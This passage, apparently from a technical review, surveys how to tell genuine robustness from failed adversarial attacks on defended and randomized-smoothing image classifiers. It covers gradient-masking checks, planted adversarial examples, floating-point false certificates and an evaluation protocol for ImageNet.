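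The directions differed far more. Successive gradients had a cosine of about 0.8 on the ordinary network and about −0.2 on the new one. A negative cosine means that the attack keeps partly reversing its previous step, as if it were stepping back and forth across a narrow ridge. The surface therefore seems to bend sharply over the attack's step length of 0.3. Shorter steps, or the Gaussian averaging of Eustratiadis and colleagues, would be worth trying. Zou and colleagues leave attacks designed for these classifiers to future work.

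Their stronger claim is about combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. The combined version kept 32.4% accuracy under the full AutoAttack, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. This advantage may be real, but its size is uncertain because direct attacks still miss many of the combined version's adversarial examples. PGD using the combined network's gradients left accuracy at about 47%, while adversarial examples transferred from the ordinary adversarially trained network reduced it to 22.6%.

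The baseline is weak as well. Adversarial training alone gave 4.96% under PGD, no better than the 5.00% without it. This is unsurprising, because the attack's permitted norm of 7.0 is more than ten times the size of the perturbations used in training. A perturbation of that norm, spread evenly, changes every pixel value by 32 brightness levels. The reinforcement-learning networks also trained for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the ordinary ones, which may account for some of the difference.

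### Beyond the certified radius

A bad gradient can inflate the robustness measured by attacks outside a smoothed classifier's certified radius, but not the certificate itself, which comes from counting votes and applying a theorem. DiffPure is closely related to smoothed classifiers. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) evaluates a purifier as a deterministic classifier defined by its average over infinitely many runs. For a purifier without guidance, such as DiffPure, taking the majority vote over those runs instead gives a smoothed classifier whose base classifier is the denoiser and the ordinary network together.

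With the 100 noising steps that Lee and Kim used in many of their tests, the noise is equivalent to a σ of about 0.17. At that noise level, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies would certify a radius of at most about 0.64, and a unanimous vote of ten would certify practically nothing. The attacks on CIFAR-10 could move an image by up to 1.74. At that distance, DiffPure's accuracy under a majority vote of ten was 72% when the attacker used BPDA and 39% with corrected gradients. The change of attack would not have affected a certificate for the same classifier at radius 0.5.

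## Tests that separate robustness from a failed attack

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is faulty, and trying a stronger attack settles which only if it succeeds. Diagnostic tests instead check whether the attack worked properly. Researchers designed most of these tests for ordinary networks, and several give misleading results on a smoothed classifier unless they are adapted.

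### Attacks inside the certified radius

One test uses the certificates. It involves attacking 500 correctly classified images, each with a perturbation of norm at most 0.9R, where R is the image's certified radius, and then repeating the vote on the final images with fresh noise. Almost every attack should fail. Each certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.001, so on average at most 0.5 of the 500 should be wrong. The chance of three or more wrong certificates is at most about 1.4%, so three confirmed successful attacks are a warning.

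The vote has to include many noisy copies. With σ = 0.5 and R = 0.64, an alteration of size 0.9R can lower the correct class's share to 55% without violating the certificate. A vote of 100 copies would then choose the wrong class about 13% of the time, while a vote of 10,000 would practically never do so.

A warning here points to a fault in the certificate or the code, such as a system that discards noisy copies, a norm measured from the wrong image, or a rounding problem. The test cannot detect a weak attack, because an attack that does nothing passes it.

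### Success as the attack grows stronger

Athalye and colleagues described five signs of gradient masking, which later authors turned into a checklist:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the norm still fail on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger permitted norm does not raise the success rate.

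An attack without a norm limit should succeed on almost every image, because the permitted set contains pictures of every class. On ImageNet, the step size must also increase when the limit is removed. If the pixel values of two photographs typically differ by 0.3, the photographs are about 116 apart in L2 distance, and 100 steps of 20/255 cover at most 7.8. Abstentions should be counted separately, because the sign that the attack has failed is an image on which the correct class still wins.

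An attack's success rate should not fall by more than sampling error when the attacker adds steps, restarts or noise samples. The step length must stay the same when steps are added. The defender's number of votes must also stay fixed, because it affects how often the classifier abstains. With many restarts, some images will appear to succeed by chance if each is checked with only a few votes, so the chosen image needs one final test with many votes on fresh noise.

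It also matters whether success has stopped rising. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, defend ImageNet classifiers by passing each image through one of four small filters, picked at random. They train the filters so that their gradients point in different directions. For one classifier, accuracy under PGD depended heavily on the number of EOT samples per step:

| Largest change per pixel value | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
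|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

The defence passes the usual check, because more samples never made the attack weaker. But the headline accuracy for this classifier at 4/255 is 56.7%, close to the five-sample result and about 18 points above the 20-sample result. Random sampling is also inefficient with only four filters, because an attacker could average the gradients through all four exactly, using less computation than five random draws.

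A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, so the white-box attack should do at least as well. Good baselines for an attack on a smoothed classifier are PGD on the base classifier, adversarial examples from another smoothed network, and a query attack that gets as many votes per query as the final evaluation uses. Using fewer votes weakens the query attack and makes the white-box attack look better than it is.

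*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) uses the black-box check and two others. It reports 82% to 92% accuracy against transferred adversarial examples and cites this high accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. The accuracy is evidence only when compared with the white-box results, because transferred examples are often weak.

Random search needs the least adaptation. On ImageNet, a random perturbation of norm r typically moves an image only about r/388 towards or away from a flat boundary, so the search's failure is almost no evidence of robustness, although its success would be a serious warning.

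A defence can pass all five checks and still depend on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) show this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* with parametric noise injection, a defence that adds noise inside the network and whose designers had reported that it passed the checklist. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, one version raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack used 25 EOT samples per step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 configurations tested. They recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but acknowledge that this will not catch every case.

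### Comparing an attack with a certificate

Accuracy under attack should never be lower than certified accuracy at the same distance. Li (2026) compared the two in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, using language models that classify network traffic. The smoothing adds noise only to features that an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes. There are 14 of these features in one data set and 25 in the other. The attack ran PGD on a different kind of model and transferred the altered inputs to the language models. It limited the change to each feature separately (an ℓ∞ limit), whereas the certificates use the ℓ2 norm.

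| Data set | Limit per feature | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy at the same number | ℓ2 radius that covers the limit | Certified accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.05 | 91.4% | 67.5% | 0.187 | 55.0% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.15 | 91.4% | 59.4% | 0.561 | 0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.05 | 98.4% | 81.7% | 0.250 | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 100% | 70.0% | 0.750 | 0% |

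Li compared the third and fourth columns and found the expected order in every row, but acknowledges that they describe different sets of attacks. A change of 0.05 in each of 14 features has an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 × √14, or 0.187, so the certified radius must be at least that large to cover it. The last column contains zeros because the number of votes limits the certified radius. With 200 votes and σ = 0.25, the radius cannot exceed 0.456, which is less than the 0.561 needed to cover a change of 0.15 in each feature.

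Li also admits that the denominators differ. Accuracy under attack counts only samples that the classifier got right before the attack, while certified accuracy counts all samples. Li's other results suggest that the CIC classifier was right on about 79% of samples before the attack. If so, its 91.4% accuracy under attack is about 72% of all samples, and the gap at 0.05 is about 17 points (72% against 55%) rather than the 24 in the original comparison.

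The table also shows that tripling the limit did not raise the attack's success rate on the CIC data, and that on HIKARI the rate fell from 1.6% to zero. That fall may be only a sample or two, but an attack that does no better with triple the limit is probably too weak to be a good test of the classifier.

The same conversion shrinks the radius more for photographs. Cullen and colleagues prove in *Position* that a certificate in one norm may not cover smaller attacks in another norm. If every pixel value changes, an ℓ2 radius of R covers changes of only up to R/√d each, where d is the number of pixel values. For an ImageNet image with R = 0.64, that is 0.4 of one brightness level.

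Even with matching norms, comparing accuracy under attack with certified accuracy is unlikely to expose a weak attack, because a weaker attack leaves accuracy further above the certificate. Guesmi and Shafique compare DRIFT's 65% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5 with a certified 56% for a smoothed ResNet-50, and note that the two are not equivalent guarantees. The 65% is an upper bound on DRIFT's robust accuracy and the 56% is a lower bound on the ResNet-50's, so these figures don't show which is more robust.

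### Agreement between gradient estimates

To measure sampling error, draw two independent sets of n noisy copies of the same image, compute a gradient from each, and take the cosine between the two. If the true gradient has length s and each estimate has an independent error of length e, then

cosine between the estimates ≈ s² / (s² + e²) = c²

where c is the cosine between one estimate and the true gradient. An agreement of 0.01 therefore means that each estimate has a cosine of about 0.1 with the truth. In 150,528 dimensions, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so 0.01 can be a real signal, though errors concentrated in fewer dimensions raise the chance level. Averaging over 50 images helps.

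The agreement an attack needs depends on its reach. For example, to get to a flat boundary 1.5 away with a reach of 7.84, an attack needs an average cosine of about 0.19 with the right direction, which corresponds to an agreement of about 0.04. A much lower agreement suggests that the attack needs more copies or longer steps.

Two gradient estimates can also agree and both be wrong. They may both follow the gradient of the soft average when the hard vote depends on something else. On a flat part of the surface, both samples may miss the rare noisy copies that carry the useful gradient, so that the estimates agree on a small, irrelevant slope found in all the other copies.

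### Finite differences

A finite-difference check compares the computed gradient with measured changes in the loss. For a direction v of length 1 and a small distance h, the two sides of

v · ∇L(x) ≈ ( L(x + hv) − L(x − hv) ) / 2h

should be nearly equal. On a smoothed classifier, both losses have to use the same noisy copies, or sampling error swamps the slope. A clear mismatch means that the code computes the wrong gradient or that the surface has jumps. With shared noise the test cannot detect sampling error, because it checks the gradient of one particular sample, so it complements the agreement test.

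Guesmi and Shafique ran this check on ten random directions per image. The median gradient length was 1.67, and the median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they took as evidence that the gradients were informative. But in an ImageNet image, a gradient of length 1.67 has a typical slope of 1.67/388, or 0.004, along a random direction. The mismatch was at least as large as this slope, so a computed gradient of all zeros might have scored as well. They also ignored the filters on the backward pass when computing the gradient, which could have caused some of the mismatch.

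Rounding is also a problem at their smallest h, 0.0001. A slope of 0.004 then changes the loss by less than 0.000001 between the two points, only about seven times the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers just above 1.

Measuring along the gradient would avoid most of this. The expected slope would then be the full 1.67, so a mismatch of 0.005 would be an error of 0.3%.

A smoothed classifier also needs a check that the computed direction changes the vote. The check is to move the image 0.5 along that direction and count 10,000 votes before and after. If σ = 0.5 and the image starts three standard deviations from a flat boundary, moving straight toward the boundary lowers the correct class's share from 99.87% to 97.7%, far more than the sampling error. Moving in a direction that has a cosine of only 0.19 with the direct path would lower it by just 0.1 percentage points, too little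 to detect reliably with 10,000 votes.

### Loss-surface plots

A loss plot evaluates the loss on a grid of altered images x + au + bv, where u and v are two perpendicular directions. Every grid point should use the same noise samples, because fresh noise at each point adds sampling error that makes a smooth surface look jagged. The plot then shows the surface for only one set of noise samples, so a second plot with different noise is useful for checking whether the slope persists.

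The DRIFT plot covers a 41 by 41 grid along two random directions and uses the same 128 filter draws at every point. The surface is smooth and almost flat, with no steps or plateaus, and the loss varies by only about 0.00005 across it. Guesmi and Shafique conclude from the plot that the defence does not rely on gradient obfuscation.

The scale of the plot explains both the smoothness and the tiny variation. The plot extends 3/255, or 0.012, from the image in each direction, while an attack limited to 4/255 per pixel value can move an ImageNet image by up to 6.1, about 500 times as far. Almost any differentiable function looks like a plane over so short a distance. The variation is also small because the plot follows random directions, along which the slope is usually smaller than along the gradient. The median gradient would typically produce a variation of about 0.0001 along each axis, so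 the plot is compatible with an ordinary gradient.

A smooth plot is equally compatible with a useless gradient. In the flat-boundary example at σ = 0.5, an image four standard deviations from the boundary has a slope of 0.0003. Even along the steepest direction, a plot of this width would vary by only 0.000007 and look like a smooth plane, yet an attack using a few hundred noisy copies would have almost no usable signal. A smooth plot rules out jagged gradients at its own scale, but not flatness or sharp bends farther out.

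A more useful plot has the computed gradient as one axis, covers the full permitted norm, and shows Φ⁻¹ of the correct class's vote share with error bars. This value falls steadily as the input moves towards a flat decision boundary, even where the cross-entropy looks level. Where the vote is unanimous, the plot can show only a bound on the value.

### Indicators of attack failure

Other tests use the record of the attack itself. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six indicators and a fix for each. All six need some change for a smoothed classifier:

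| Failure | Warning on an ordinary network | Change for a smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Test the soft average instead of the hard vote |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points within 0.001 of the image | Replace with the agreement test |
| Silent success | The final image is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Confirm the earlier image with a large fresh vote |
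| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss | Measure the loss on a separate, fixed set of noise |
| Failed transfer | The attack fools the model it used for gradients but not the real one | Compare the soft average with the hard vote |
| Failure without limits | An attack with no norm limit fails | Extend the reach and count abstentions separately |

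The changes matter for the instability indicator, for example. If each point used 100 fresh noisy copies, sampling error alone would trigger the indicator on nearly every confidently classified image. It would almost never trigger if the points shared the same noise, because at σ = 0.5 a move of 0.001 changes the exact smoothed probability by at most 0.0008.

Pintor and colleagues apply the indicators in a set order. They check for missing gradients and unstable losses on ten images, fix any problem, and only then run the full attack. They next check for silent successes, incomplete optimisation and failed transfer, and finally test the attack without limits. Silent success came from a fault in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image on the path even if an earlier one had fooled the network.

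Fixing the attacks greatly reduced the defences' measured accuracy. One ensemble defence kept 48% accuracy under ten PGD steps and 0% under 100. For k-WTA, the network with a discontinuous activation function, the original attack triggered four indicators and left 67% accuracy. Averaging over 2,000 nearby points, keeping the best image and running the attack for longer reduced this to 9%, though two indicators still triggered. No indicator triggered on an adversarially trained network with 48% accuracy, and the researchers considered that evaluation sound.

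Pintor and colleagues then tested six published robust classifiers, and the unbounded attack failed on at least two of ten images for each. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong. That indicator tests the loss surface far from the image, and an attack can stall there yet work well at 8/255. Ten images is also a very small sample. Four failures out of ten, for example, is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. They also warn that an evaluation that triggers none of the six indicators does not prove robustness.

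### Planted adversarial examples

A more demanding test gives the attack a target that certainly exists. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build a new two-class problem around each test image:

1. Sample some points well inside the permitted ball around the image and some on its surface.
2. Run all of them through the defended network up to its last layer.
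3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the surface points, and skip the image if the separation is not perfect.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier. Every surface point is now an adversarial example, so a competent attack should find one.
5. Try as many random points as the attack had queries, to see how easy the problem is.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images and clearly beats random search. Moving the new boundary closer to the surface points makes the test harder, because it leaves a smaller target. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds.

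The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. One attack, whose code let the network's normalisation layers keep adapting during the attack, scored 4%. Freezing those layers and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 100% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60% to at most 1%.

The test wrongly passed two flawed evaluations and wrongly failed four improved attacks that broke the real defences. In the first flawed evaluation, the attack tried to change the predicted label even when that label was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected the network's errors. The test could not expose this flaw because the planted problem has no misclassified starting images. In the second, random search alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the planted problem was too easy.

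The 13 defences did not include a smoothed classifier, for which planting is harder. Averaging over noise removes the effect of a single mislabelled point, so most noisy copies of the planted image must fall in the new class while most copies of the original stay in the old one. Noisy copies of two images a distance D apart overlap, and no classifier can get more than Φ(D/2σ) of both sets right. For D = 1 and σ = 0.5 that limit is 84%, but a majority is enough to win the vote. A boundary 0.9 from the original and 0.1 from the planted image would put 96% of the original's copies and 58% of the planted image's copies in the intended classes. This would give the attack a small target, which a vote of 10,000 copies can verify. The new last layer would have to be trained on noisy copies of both images, and some images would be excluded from the test because the network's features do not preserve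 the planted difference.

A control that takes less compute replaces the whole network with a linear classifier whose boundary lies at a known distance. The soft version gives exact gradients, so the attack should recover that distance almost exactly. This exposes errors in the step length, projection, clipping and voting, but doesn't test the real network's gradients.

### Rounding errors

The smoothing theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses this to construct false certificates. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value *a*, rounding limits the possible results. The paper's one-pixel classifier subtracts *a* from its input, adds *a* back, and returns 1 if the result exactly equals the input. In effect, it tests whether the input could have come from adding noise to *a*.

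With a pixel value of a = 210/255, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the base classifier returned 1 for every copy. This gave a certified radius of 1.26, or 1.9 with the usual Clopper–Pearson bound. But at a pixel value of 0, which is 0.82 away and so within both radii, it returned 1 for only 46% of the copies, and the smoothed classifier's prediction changed.

The effect is stronger for whole images. Two brightness values that differ by 2/255 can produce slightly different sets of noisy values, so a noisy copy of one has less than a 99% chance of being a possible noisy copy of the other. Across 1,536 such values, half of those in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that every noisy copy is also possible for the other image is below one in a million. The theorem depends on the noisy copies of nearby images overlapping, but in computer arithmetic they may hardly overlap. Voráček and Hein prove that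 a classifier exists with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though each image has an adversarial example within distance 1.

These classifiers were built to exploit rounding. For the ordinary image classifiers tested, a sound version of the procedure gave very similar certificates, so rounding is an unlikely cause of an odd ImageNet curve. The sound version takes almost no extra computation for images, so it is worth using whenever someone has an incentive to cheat.

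Simpler numerical faults are more likely in an attack:

- In single precision, a softmax probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1. The loss, and often its gradient, then becomes zero. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids this.
- Saving an attacked photograph as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every value to a whole brightness level, which completely deletes a perturbation of norm 0.5 spread evenly.
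- The code should recompute the norm of every final perturbation from the original image, and the network should be in evaluation mode throughout.

### A protocol for a stepped ImageNet curve

Suppose an attack on a smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.5 succeeds on 82% of photographs, and the curve of successes against perturbation norm rises in steps. Any of the reasons in the case study by Cullen and colleagues could explain the steps. The checks below start with the quick ones that could make the rest pointless.

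**Sample size.** Choose the settings on one set of photographs and measure on 500 others that the classifier gets right. The 82% then has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The curve as a whole needs a wider band, because a reader will look for steps everywhere along it. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result on estimated distributions, gives a 95% band of

± √( ln(40) / 2m )

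for m photographs. That is 19 points either way for 50 photographs, 6 for 500 and 3 for 2,000. If a smooth curve fits inside the band, the steps need no further explanation.

To check the certificates and code, an evaluator recomputes the norms, runs the linear control, and attacks inside the certified radii. Three or more confirmed successes out of 500 mean that the certificate or the code is faulty, and the curve cannot be interpreted until someone finds the fault.

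One test repeats the vote on the final images of the 90 failures, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. If a wrong class wins, the attack had succeeded and the original vote was too small to confirm it. If no class wins, the photograph counts separately as an abstention. If most failures fall into these two groups, the curve's upper plateau mainly reflects the rule for counting success. Only photographs on which the correct class still wins go on to the later checks of the attack.

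An evaluator can test a jump in the results by adding settings between the existing ones and bisecting every successful perturbation back to the decision boundary. If the jump then spreads out, it came from the coarse grid of settings or the attack's long steps.

To test whether an attack stopped too early, researchers can take each photograph it failed to break and continue the attack for another 100 steps from where it stopped, then separately restart it for 100 steps with new noise. Both runs use the same number of extra steps, so comparing them shows whether the attack needed to go further or needed different noise. If continuing breaks 24 photographs that restarting does not, and restarting breaks six that continuing does not, the probability of so uneven a split by chance is about 0.0014 by a sign test, which indicates that the attack had stopped too early. If neither run breaks more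 photographs, further steps or restarts of the same attack are unlikely to help.

The gradient test measures how closely independent gradients agree on up to 50 photographs where the attack failed and up to 50 where it succeeded, first with 100 noisy copies and then with 1,600. If the gradients for the failures show almost no agreement at 100 copies but clear agreement at 1,600, the attack is rerun on those photographs with 1,600 copies per step. Any new successes would show that flat regions caused the plateau. If the gradients don't agree even at 1,600 copies, the result for those photographs is recorded as "unresolved", not "robust".

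One test is to run the attack on 100 problems with planted adversarial examples. If it succeeds on 95, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 89% to 98%, so a narrow pass is not conclusive. If the attack clearly fails this test, its failures elsewhere are only weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

A replication keeps the settings fixed and repeats the measurement on 500 new photographs, with at least one different attack. If the first curve rose by 15 points between norms of 2.0 and 2.2, the replication counts the new photographs in that interval and compares the count with those in neighbouring intervals. A jump that recurs at the same norm for different attacks is good evidence that many boundaries lie at that distance, while a jump that moves when the attack changes is caused by the attack.

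Photographs that survive every attack are still guaranteed robust only within their certified radii. The results should list them separately from abstentions, with exact confidence intervals for both.

### Cost and evaluation criteria

Most of the diagnostics take much less computing time than the experiment they check. Gao and colleagues measure an attack's computation as its steps multiplied by its noise samples, so 100 steps with 128 noisy copies on 500 photographs take 6.4 million gradient computations. If a gradient takes as long as three plain runs of the network, the attack takes about six hours on the hardware that needed 110 seconds per certificate in 2019. Certifying the same photographs with 100,000 copies each takes 15 hours. Repeating the vote on all 500 final images takes an hour and a half, the reach test about two hours, and measuring gradient agreement about 20 minutes. Only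 replication, with a second attack and new photographs, takes as long as the original experiment.

In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues call for clearer criteria for evaluating certification methods. They want researchers to use a shared framework and data closer to real uses, and to report memory, running time and how much of the work can run in parallel. Their example to follow is an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, which compares success rates and running times using common code and prescribed hardware but does not cover randomised smoothing. These changes would help people choose between methods, but would not show whether an attack had failed for technical reasons. For example, the running times in their own ImageNet comparison do not show how far PGD can reach.

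Requiring a fixed set of attacks would not settle the question either. When Pintor and colleagues ran AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step length, against one detector-based defence, the defended model's accuracy was 3% with one loss function and 68% with another. It would be more useful to have a standard that requires researchers to report the number and length of steps, the noise samples per step, the votes per decision, the abstentions, and the norm of the smallest successful perturbation for every image. Publishing these takes almost no computation, and other researchers could then check for limited reach, a coarse grid or a small sample without repeating the attack.
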